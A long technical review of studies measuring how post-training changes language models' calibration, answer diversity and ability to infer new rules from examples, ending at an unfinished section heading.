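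The models were more confident in an answer from the assistant than in the same answer from the user. The average difference was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. If the models were mainly trying to agree with the user, we would see the opposite. The researchers inserted the assistant's answers themselves in the multiple-choice test, but the effect also appeared on questions without listed options. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average difference reached 19.5 points. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, showed differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU.

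This suggests a simple repair, which is to present the model's answer back to it as the user's and ask how likely that answer is to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced ECE on P(True) from 0.233 to 0.161, which is better than the base model's 0.191. Gemma 3 4B improved from 0.655 to 0.403, still much worse than its base model's 0.021.

The repair may do little more than lower the model's confidence in every answer. Three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so any general reduction would improve the scores. A constant confidence of 25 per cent would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188 on this test. After the repair, P(True) had an average Brier score of 0.208, worse than the constant, while the base models averaged 0.163. Reframing takes little effort and is worth trying, but a developer should also check whether it helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

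These results seem to conflict with *Just Ask for Calibration*. With the chat template, the six tuned models' stated percentages were much less well calibrated than their token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.61 compared with 0.22. But the models in the 2023 study rated guesses they had just made, while those in the 2026 study rated every option, including ones they would have rejected. A tuned model might state sensible confidence in its best guess and still be far too confident in any answer attributed to it. The studies also used different models, questions and ways of estimating probabilities, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

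All six pairs consist of a base model and a released assistant, so the 13-point rise measures the whole of post-training.

### When calibration over meanings survives

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 per cent. The model's answer counts as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer.

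They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Every prompt included five worked examples. As their theory predicts, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and those with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. Many of the tuned models were overconfident.

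Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even in base models. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts at each problem gave a different answer. If 30 of the 50 attempts at each problem give the same answer and that answer is always right, the model has 60 per cent confidence and 100 per cent accuracy. So a researcher who compares a base model's short answers with a tuned model's step-by-step reasoning could mistake the effect of reasoning for damage from tuning.

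To test whether calibration depends on a model anticipating its own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's spread of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier. Based on their theory, they would not expect good calibration on questions about common misconceptions, because these differ too much from the training text.

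One of their experiments comes much closer to isolating the preference stage. It compares Mistral-7B with two versions tuned from it, one with SFT and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the SFT model, whose calibration stayed closer to the base model's. This matches the theory's prediction, since SFT uses the prediction loss and DPO doesn't. But the experiment covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and it can't separate the effect of the DPO method from that of the data used with it.

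*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The preferred answers for DPO were the same labels used in SFT, and the rejected answers were random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text. Nobody judged which answer sounded better, so a preference for confident language can't explain the DPO result. But the pairs were unlike ordinary preference data, and the starting model had already been post-trained.

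### Frontier models in 2026

Developers of frontier models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Most of the available figures come from outside tests of finished assistants, so they can't show how tuning changed calibration.

Some models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) were fairly well calibrated. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, although a human tester did better than any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 (82.7 per cent, compared with 76.0) but had a slightly higher ECE of 0.086. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a much higher ECE of 0.344. Claude Sonnet's ECE fell from 0.169 in version 4 to 0.110 in version 4.5 and 0.096 in version 4.6.

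*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of reasoning about proofs. At the highest level of confidence, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Users could therefore rely much more safely on GPT-5.2's most confident answers in this test than on Gemini's.

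Mistakes in a benchmark can make a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 per cent on the revised items and from 45 to 36 per cent over the whole exam. Researchers should therefore check the answer key before concluding that a model is overconfident, particularly on hard questions.

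Even so, the stated confidence of some recent models is very little use for judging their reliability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions they had to answer as agents. In the standard condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 per cent or more. Its average confidence was 98.5 per cent, but only 82.9 per cent of those answers were right. Nearly all of its answers fell in that range, so a user has almost no way to tell which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range.

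## Measuring the variety of answers

Researchers measure variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and calculating how much all the answers differ from one another. Comparisons between checkpoints need the same number of answers and the same sampling settings for each checkpoint.

Karouzos and colleagues used this procedure at every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, and drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. If a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

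### Wording, meaning and logic

| What the score compares | How to calculate it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | Count the different words and short phrases in all the answers together, and divide by the number expected from random draws | Higher means less repetition |
| Meaning (SBERT distance) | Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distance between all pairs | 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning |
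| Effective number of answers (Vendi score) | Use the same embeddings to work out how many completely different answers would have the same spread | From 1 up to the number of answers |
| Logical content (NLI) | Use a classifier to judge whether statements in one answer imply or contradict those in another | 0 means they imply each other, 1 means neither, and above 1 means more contradiction than implication |

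The two scores for meaning have short definitions:

SBERT distance = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of answers

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

- e_i is the embedding of answer i.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones.
- λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of all these similarities, divided by the number of answers.

Suppose a model is asked for a birthday present idea 16 times and gives the same answer about a kite eight times and the same answer about a cookbook eight times. If the two answers had unrelated embeddings, the average distance would be 0.53 and the Vendi score would be exactly 2. But both are short, friendly paragraphs about presents, so their similarity might be 0.7. The distance would then be 0.16 and the Vendi score 1.5, even though there are still two equally common ideas. Neither score counts distinct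 ideas, but both are useful for comparing checkpoints on the same prompts.

Embeddings can also miss disagreement. "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should not rise" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The NLI classifier is meant to catch the contradiction, but Karouzos and colleagues use it to compare the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look unrelated.

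For very short answers, a researcher can count exact matches. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, did this for the names of characters in stories by 20 language models. Two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen at random from 14 equally common names. Banning the most overused names mostly made the models overuse other names, so a researcher who counted only the banned names would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

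### When wording and meaning move in opposite directions

The finished Olmo 3 assistants wrote stories that were much more alike in meaning than the base model's, but more varied in wording. Such an assistant might write about a lonely lighthouse keeper 16 times and describe the sea differently each time. From the base model to the finished Think model, the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

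Part of the rise in the wording score may have little to do with variety between answers. The score pools all 16 answers, so a phrase that one answer repeats 10 times lowers it as much as a phrase that appears once in each of 10 answers. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and tuning that stops this would raise the score even if the stories stayed as similar to one another as before.

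The two scores sometimes move in the same direction. On GSM8K's word problems, the wording score fell from 0.45 to 0.32 and the meaning score from 0.17 to 0.05. Across all 15 tasks, however, Think's average wording score rose from 0.42 to 0.58 while its average meaning score fell from 0.32 to 0.12, so measuring only wording would have shown an increase in variety.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

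The next table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning each training stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of stages with different data. The RL-Zero figure summarizes six models that the developers trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Base variety left |
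|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | One stage | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, before it was trained on any preference data. Karouzos and colleagues think the SFT data are a likely cause. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the reasoning examples, and a model trained to imitate two similar models will probably write like them.

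The −38 for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of SFT, the first of which it shares with Think. The first round reduced variety to 38 per cent of the base level. The second, which used examples from a wider range of sources, raised it to 62 per cent, so SFT can also restore some of the lost variety.

DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct, more than a third of its remaining variety. It removed about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already narrowed so much that DPO had little left to remove. But the preference data also differed, with Instruct's including conversations with several turns and extra pairs judged by a GPT model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

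The changes varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. DPO reduced the variety of Instruct's answers by 63 points on predicting the output of programs and 48 on questions about common misconceptions, but by only 9 on story writing, where SFT had already reduced it by 49. On GSM8K, DPO increased variety by 21 points. On news summaries, DPO reduced variety by 53 points, but Instruct's win rate against reference summaries rose from 20 to 95 per cent in the same step, so many of the lost summaries were probably bad.

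Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, which makes their 93 per cent less impressive. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A language model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. Reinforcement learning that improved the models as much as full post-training might leave less variety.

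The shared temperature doesn't explain the losses, because the base model was even more varied at its recommended setting.

Karouzos and colleagues also ran the Think models with their written reasoning switched off. This did not bring variety back on most tasks, but it did on summaries of Reddit posts, an exception to their conclusion that it never does. There, the finished Think model's meaning score rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, winning 12.5 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38.2 per cent, so much of the recovered variety may have been error.

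All these results come from a single 7-billion-parameter base model and one developer's data. Think and Instruct differed in the sources and format of their SFT data and in the checkpoint SFT started from, so this study cannot establish that the number of source models caused the difference. Other model families may also behave differently. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, and Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did.

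### Games that reward unpredictability

A second family does show a loss at the preference stage. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Tülu 3 models tuned from them. The models played rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered each model's most likely move, so predictable models lost heavily. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

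| Game and model size | Ideal random player | Base | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hiding, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hiding, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

DPO lowered the score in all four rows, by between 9.5 and 36.4 points. SFT lowered it more than DPO did in the hiding game, while DPO lowered it more in rock paper scissors. Differences in chat format might explain some of the gap between the base and SFT models, but they are less likely to explain the gap between two Tülu models.

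When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but their answers were much more evenly spread. When asked for ten numbers at once, most of the larger tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeating any. A random sequence of ten such numbers most often has three repeats. The base models' sequences also most often had three, while the tuned models' most often had none, so evenly spread answers can still be easy to predict.

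In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the 70-billion-parameter base model's poem the most original on all four topics but preferred it on only one. Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), while pleasantness had a modest positive one (0.34). The contest compared the base model with two finished assistants, so the results reflect post-training as a whole.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

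Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied by removing wrong ones, which isn't damage. To separate this loss of variety from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers to each prompt and then among only the correct ones.

| Meaning score | Base, all answers | Think, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, correct only |
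|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.333 | 0.187 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.064 |

They report that 83.4 per cent of the loss of variety on IFEval remained when they looked only at correct answers. For MBPP they give 38 per cent, but this doesn't fit their own averages, in which variety fell by 0.202 among all answers and by 0.132 among correct ones, or 65 per cent as much. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62 per cent, so 38 per cent may be the share of the loss that disappeared when they excluded wrong answers. If so, most of the loss on both tasks was a narrowing among correct answers.

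On HumanEval, another programming test, less than 10 per cent of the loss was of this kind. This figure is less reliable because the base model solved few problems. A problem counts only if the model gives at least two correct answers to it, so the base model's score probably comes from a few of the easiest problems.

Whether a narrower range of correct answers is a problem depends on what the user wants. A student who needs the answer to an equation doesn't mind if the model always solves it the same way, but variety matters a great deal to someone who asks for ten slogans or wants to hear the main positions on a moral question. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think's answers varied 78 per cent less in meaning than the base model's. They still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, but the classifier can't distinguish a range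 of views from inconsistency.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. Two of their models solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied, gained 15 points from voting, while Think with its reasoning switched off gained 7. A likely reason is that the RL-Zero model's mistakes were more scattered, so no single wrong answer got many votes. The variety of its correct solutions can't be the direct cause, because correct solutions all give the same answer.

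If tuning makes more answers usable, it can give a user more choice even if those answers are more alike. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs and eight work, each doing something different. If a tuned model writes 30 that work but they do only 12 different things, it still offers more choice. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) based a measure on this idea in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They gave Llama-based models 108 open-ended programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs.

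By this measure, the preference-tuned models were more varied than the SFT models, although their embedding distance was lower. Among only the valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more repeats. This second result agrees with the Olmo 3 results, and the studies appear to conflict because they treat bad answers differently.

The result for code comes more from reinforcement learning than from DPO. DPO's improvement over SFT was not statistically significant, but the models that finished with reinforcement learning improved on SFT by a large margin. Some of these were Tülu 3 models, whose final stage used verifiable rewards. In creative writing, DPO improved significantly on SFT, but a language model judged both the quality and the similarity of the stories. The formula for code also counts a working program and a broken one as different, which can inflate the score of a model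 that fails about half the time.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking a second assistant won't help much if every assistant narrows towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chats. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

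Jiang and colleagues don't establish why the models are alike. The models may have had similar pretraining data or similar preference tuning, or they may have been trained on text written by one another. The results therefore don't show that preference tuning made them alike.

The similarity scores are also less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests, and texts about different subjects are bound to score low. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison using answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32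 per cent of them scored above 0.8.

Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, 90 per cent used a river, and many other ideas each appeared rarely. Only 3 per cent mentioned weaving, which Jiang and colleagues had described as the theme of a second group of answers.

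Changing the prompt helped a little. In a separate test on 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on 12 topics, and the most common idea made up 48 per cent of the answers they could classify. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the obvious choice, reduced this to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't check whether the metaphors were good.

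Neither study includes a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### How much variety a model should have

A human comparison is easier when the data already exist. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used three large opinion surveys and a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Their measure is the collision ratio:

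R = (chance that two answers from the model match) / (chance that two answers from people match)

If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two of them will agree half the time. If a model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers will match 82 per cent of the time, so R, the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate, is 1.64. An R above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and an R below 1 means they vary too much. For programs, the researchers scored how similar the structures were instead of counting exact matches.

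The experiments used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On the surveys, three of the four started with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the starting values ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers. SFT on enough human answers moved R towards 1 from both directions.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of a match differs from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its examples well enough must therefore give answers about as varied as the examples, even if the examples vary little. This would explain why SFT on the work of two models could narrow Olmo 3's answers so sharply, while SFT on broader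 data brought some variety back. The experiments did not include preference tuning, whose objective is not to match a set of examples.

A model can match the variety of people's answers while favouring different answers. If 90 per cent of people say "yes" and 90 per cent of a model's answers are "no", R is exactly 1. A comparison with people therefore also has to include how often the model gives each answer.

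## Testing whether a model can still infer a new rule from examples

Abstract reasoning, as tested here, means finding an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Suppose a prompt contains "2 + 3 = 6", "4 + 1 = 6" and "5 + 5 = 11". The rule is to add one to the usual sum, so the model has to answer "3 + 3" with 7 instead of the usual 6.

Examples in a prompt often only show a language model which of its existing skills to use, which is easier than inferring a new rule. For instance, if a prompt shows film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the model can already tell the two apart. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this capability elicitation and contrast it with in-context steerability, the ability to override prior expectations and follow a new pattern given by the examples. Steerability covers more than abstract reasoning.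 It also includes predicting how a stranger will rate a film from ten of her other ratings, where there may be no rule to find.

### Reversed labels

One way to separate learning from recall is to swap the labels in the prompt, so that good reviews are marked "negative" and bad ones "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this test on PaLM, a Google base model, and on Flan-PaLM, the same model after SFT on instructions, with no preference tuning. With 16 examples of each label, Flan-PaLM was worse than PaLM at following reversed labels at every model size, so SFT had made familiar associations harder to override. But on many datasets, Flan-PaLM was better at learning labels unrelated to the text's meaning.

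In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored models' ability to follow reversed labels, even though the training data contained none.

### A comparison across 90 tasks

Sorensen and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, film ratings, poems and random draws from known distributions. Each prompt describes the task and gives a series of examples, and the model predicts each output from the examples before it. They tested the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. To be fair to the tuned models, they tried three prompt formats on each and kept the best.

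| Test | Comparisons | Tuned model worse | No significant difference | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steerability tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text steerability tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on eight ordinary capability datasets | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

On the capability datasets, which include science questions and reading comprehension, tuning mostly left accuracy unchanged or raised it. On the steerability tasks, accuracy fell five times as often as it rose, and two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer. The counts in each accuracy row add up to one less than the stated total, but this doesn't change the pattern.

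Sorensen and colleagues held back some tasks to test their own tuning method, including five with multiple-choice answers. On those five, tuning hardly changed how often the models picked the right answer. Averaged over the tasks and the three model families, accuracy was 42.6 per cent for the base models and 42.7 per cent for the tuned ones. The tuned models did worse in nine of the 15 comparisons and better in six.

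### The number game

One of the five tasks is the number game, which psychologists use to study how people generalize. A person sees a few numbers, such as 4, 16 and 12, and says whether another number, such as 63, belongs with them. The model predicts the person's next yes-or-no answer from some of their earlier judgments.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base loss | Tuned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
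| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.705 | 1.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.697 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.864 | 0.770 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all three families, while the loss rose sharply in two. Both can rise together because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, whereas the loss also depends on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A confident mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss. A model that is right 65 per cent of the time has an average loss of 0.65 if it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 65 per cent, and 1.62 if it makes the same choices with 99 per cent confidence.

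The higher loss therefore comes largely from the overconfidence that calibration tests also detect, and doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse at finding the pattern. The base models also did poorly. All six losses in the table are higher than 0.693, the loss from giving "yes" and "no" equal probability every time.

### Possible causes and a different kind of tuning

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations for the loss of steerability, and leave testing them to later work:

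- Tuning may give a model expectations so strong that examples can't easily override them.
- Developers may train too hard on tasks with a single correct answer.
- They may have fitted their models too closely to particular benchmarks.

Their alternative, Spectrum Tuning, uses the ordinary prediction loss on a different kind of data. Each training sequence contains a description and many outputs from the same source in random order, and the model learns to predict every output. One sequence might hold one person's survey answers, and another a shuffled list of Asian countries. The model has no examples when it predicts the first output, so the best it can do is spread its probability over everything that fits the description. It can lower its loss on each later output by using the earlier ones as examples.

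On the held-out multiple-choice tasks, the models trained this way had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. In the number game, all three models were 69 to 71 per cent accurate, with a loss below 0.64.

The standard Spectrum models started from the base weights, so the method prevented the damage instead of repairing it. But Sorensen and colleagues also applied it to the released, tuned models. With the standard Spectrum models' average multiple-choice loss set at 1.00, the released models' loss was 2.62 before Spectrum Tuning and 1.08 after. The base models' loss was 1.19, so about 39,000 training sequences were enough to undo all of the damage on this measure.

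The method isn't a substitute for normal post-training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, the Spectrum version of Gemma scored 5.9, while the released version scored 53.8.

### From predicting people to finding rules

These results are weak evidence of a loss of abstract reasoning. In all five held-out multiple-choice tasks, the model has to predict an individual's choices, and people are inconsistent. In one number-game example, the given numbers are 31, 3, 1 and 15, and the person's recorded answer to whether 15 belongs with them is "No", so a model that reasoned perfectly about the numbers would be marked wrong.

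The task most like finding a hidden rule uses synthetic flight preferences. The model sees which of three flights a traveller chose on several occasions, along with each flight's price, duration and number of stops, and predicts the next choice. Tuning lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in Gemma, 2.9 in Qwen and 1.8 in Llama. These drops are small, but the base models scored only 41 to 44 per cent, and guessing would give 33.

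These comparisons also measure post-training as a whole. Sorensen and colleagues say that testing intermediate checkpoints would help find the cause, but they didn't test them. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The chat prompts for Qwen3 contained an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer without the written reasoning it was built to do.

Tests with a definite rule can show more precisely where a model fails. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model the new rule, examples of it, or both. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. When a model proposed its own rule, it usually applied that rule correctly, but the rule often didn't fit the examples. The models responded differently to consistent examples and to noise, so they weren't simply falling back on ordinary arithmetic.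 This result counts against the idea that strong expectations explain every such failure, but it doesn't show whether tuning made the models worse at finding rules.

### The record on ARC puzzles

The best-known tests of rule-finding are the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Models usually read the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour.

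Finished models have improved greatly on these puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on the original ARC at low reasoning effort and 88 per cent at high. The same model scored only 3 per cent on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

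Both o3 and Astra had been through heavy post-training, so post-training as a whole is compatible with very strong performance on unfamiliar rules. The preference stage may still have reduced a larger gain from other training. The scores can't rule this out because they cover only the finished models, with no base model or intermediate checkpoint for comparison.

Scores also depend on how the developer runs the model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for ARC-AGI-2. With the fine-tuned weights held fixed, changes such as longer reasoning limits and a program to search for answers raised the score from 28.2 to 44.0 per cent. A before-and-after test needs the same reasoning budget for both checkpoints, because a difference in budget could easily hide the effect of tuning.

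Letter puzzles give similar results. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) scrambled the alphabet so that the usual next letter was wrong and models had to override a very familiar pattern. GPT-5.4, a heavily tuned model, solved 99.2 per cent of the problems at one step size and 97.3 per cent at another.

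Other kinds of rule may be harder. For *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) made 200 grid puzzles based on familiar things. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the total number of ice and water cells stays the same. They report a clear gap between the models they tested and people.

Written reasoning is another setting to hold fixed, because if a developer switches it on while adding preference tuning, a change in the score could come from either. Written reasoning hasn't always helped models infer rules. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning models were worse than other models at finding hidden rules in four games. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) also reports that models found patterns from examples more reliably when they answered directly. The later ARC results show that reasoning models don't always have this weakness.

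### Preference pairs that reward the right rule

Preference tuning can also improve rule-finding if the preference pairs are about the rule. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) started with three small models already trained with SFT on ARC-like puzzles. For each training puzzle, they paired the correct grid with a near miss and used DPO to train the models to prefer the correct one. They made some near misses by distorting the correct grid, for example by shifting everything to one side. For others, they reversed a step in the program that solves the puzzle or had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rule.

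| Model | ARC-AGI-1, SFT | ARC-AGI-1, SFT and DPO | ARC-AGI-2, SFT | ARC-AGI-2, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 61.5% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Minitron 8B | 71.3% | 72.4% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.3% | 97.0% | 30.8% | 33.1% |

These gains are small, and they come from whichever kind of near miss scored best for each model, so they look larger than they would if the kind had been chosen in advance. The ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 puzzles, each worth 0.83 points, so Minitron's gain there is only half a puzzle, and three of the four kinds of distortion lowered its score on that set. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because across four sets of puzzles, three models and four kinds of distortion, DPO raised the score in 44 of 48 cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one.

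The DPO models had also trained for longer, but extra training on correct answers doesn't always help. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred answers from Olmo 3's preference pairs, every score fell. DPO on the same pairs improved mathematics and coding, so the contrast with a worse answer seems to matter.

So DPO doesn't have to damage rule-finding. But unlike ordinary preference data, Yang and colleagues' pairs always ranked the correct grid as better, rather than one that someone judged more helpful or pleasant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a developer tunes a general assistant on judgments about essays, advice and chat.

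It also reports that, after SFT on ARC-like data, Qwen3 solved 96.5 per cent of the puzzles in ConceptARC, a set built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "outside". On 1D-ARC, which reduces the grids to a single row, Qwen3 solved only 42.8 per cent, while Llama, a much weaker model on the ordinary puzzles, solved 51.7 per cent. A model can evidently do well on familiar-looking grids and poorly on a simpler format, which is consistent with distribution narrowing.

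### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also get the right answer without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. To check for this, Beger and colleagues gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example, but it relied on arbitrary colour codes and gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the correct answer was the middle colour, a similarly odd rule happened to produce it.

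With text input and access to Python, o3 solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73 per cent for people. But for both o3 and Gemini, about 27 per cent of correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The comparison with people is rough, because they saw pictures instead of numbers, and about 19 per cent of the rules behind their correct grids couldn't be classified.

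When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. It often found the rule but failed to apply it.

Accuracy could therefore stay the same between checkpoints while the rules the model infers got better or worse. Asking the model for its rule helps, since the stated rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. But one run isn't enough. When they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles they could compare.

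### The missing comparison

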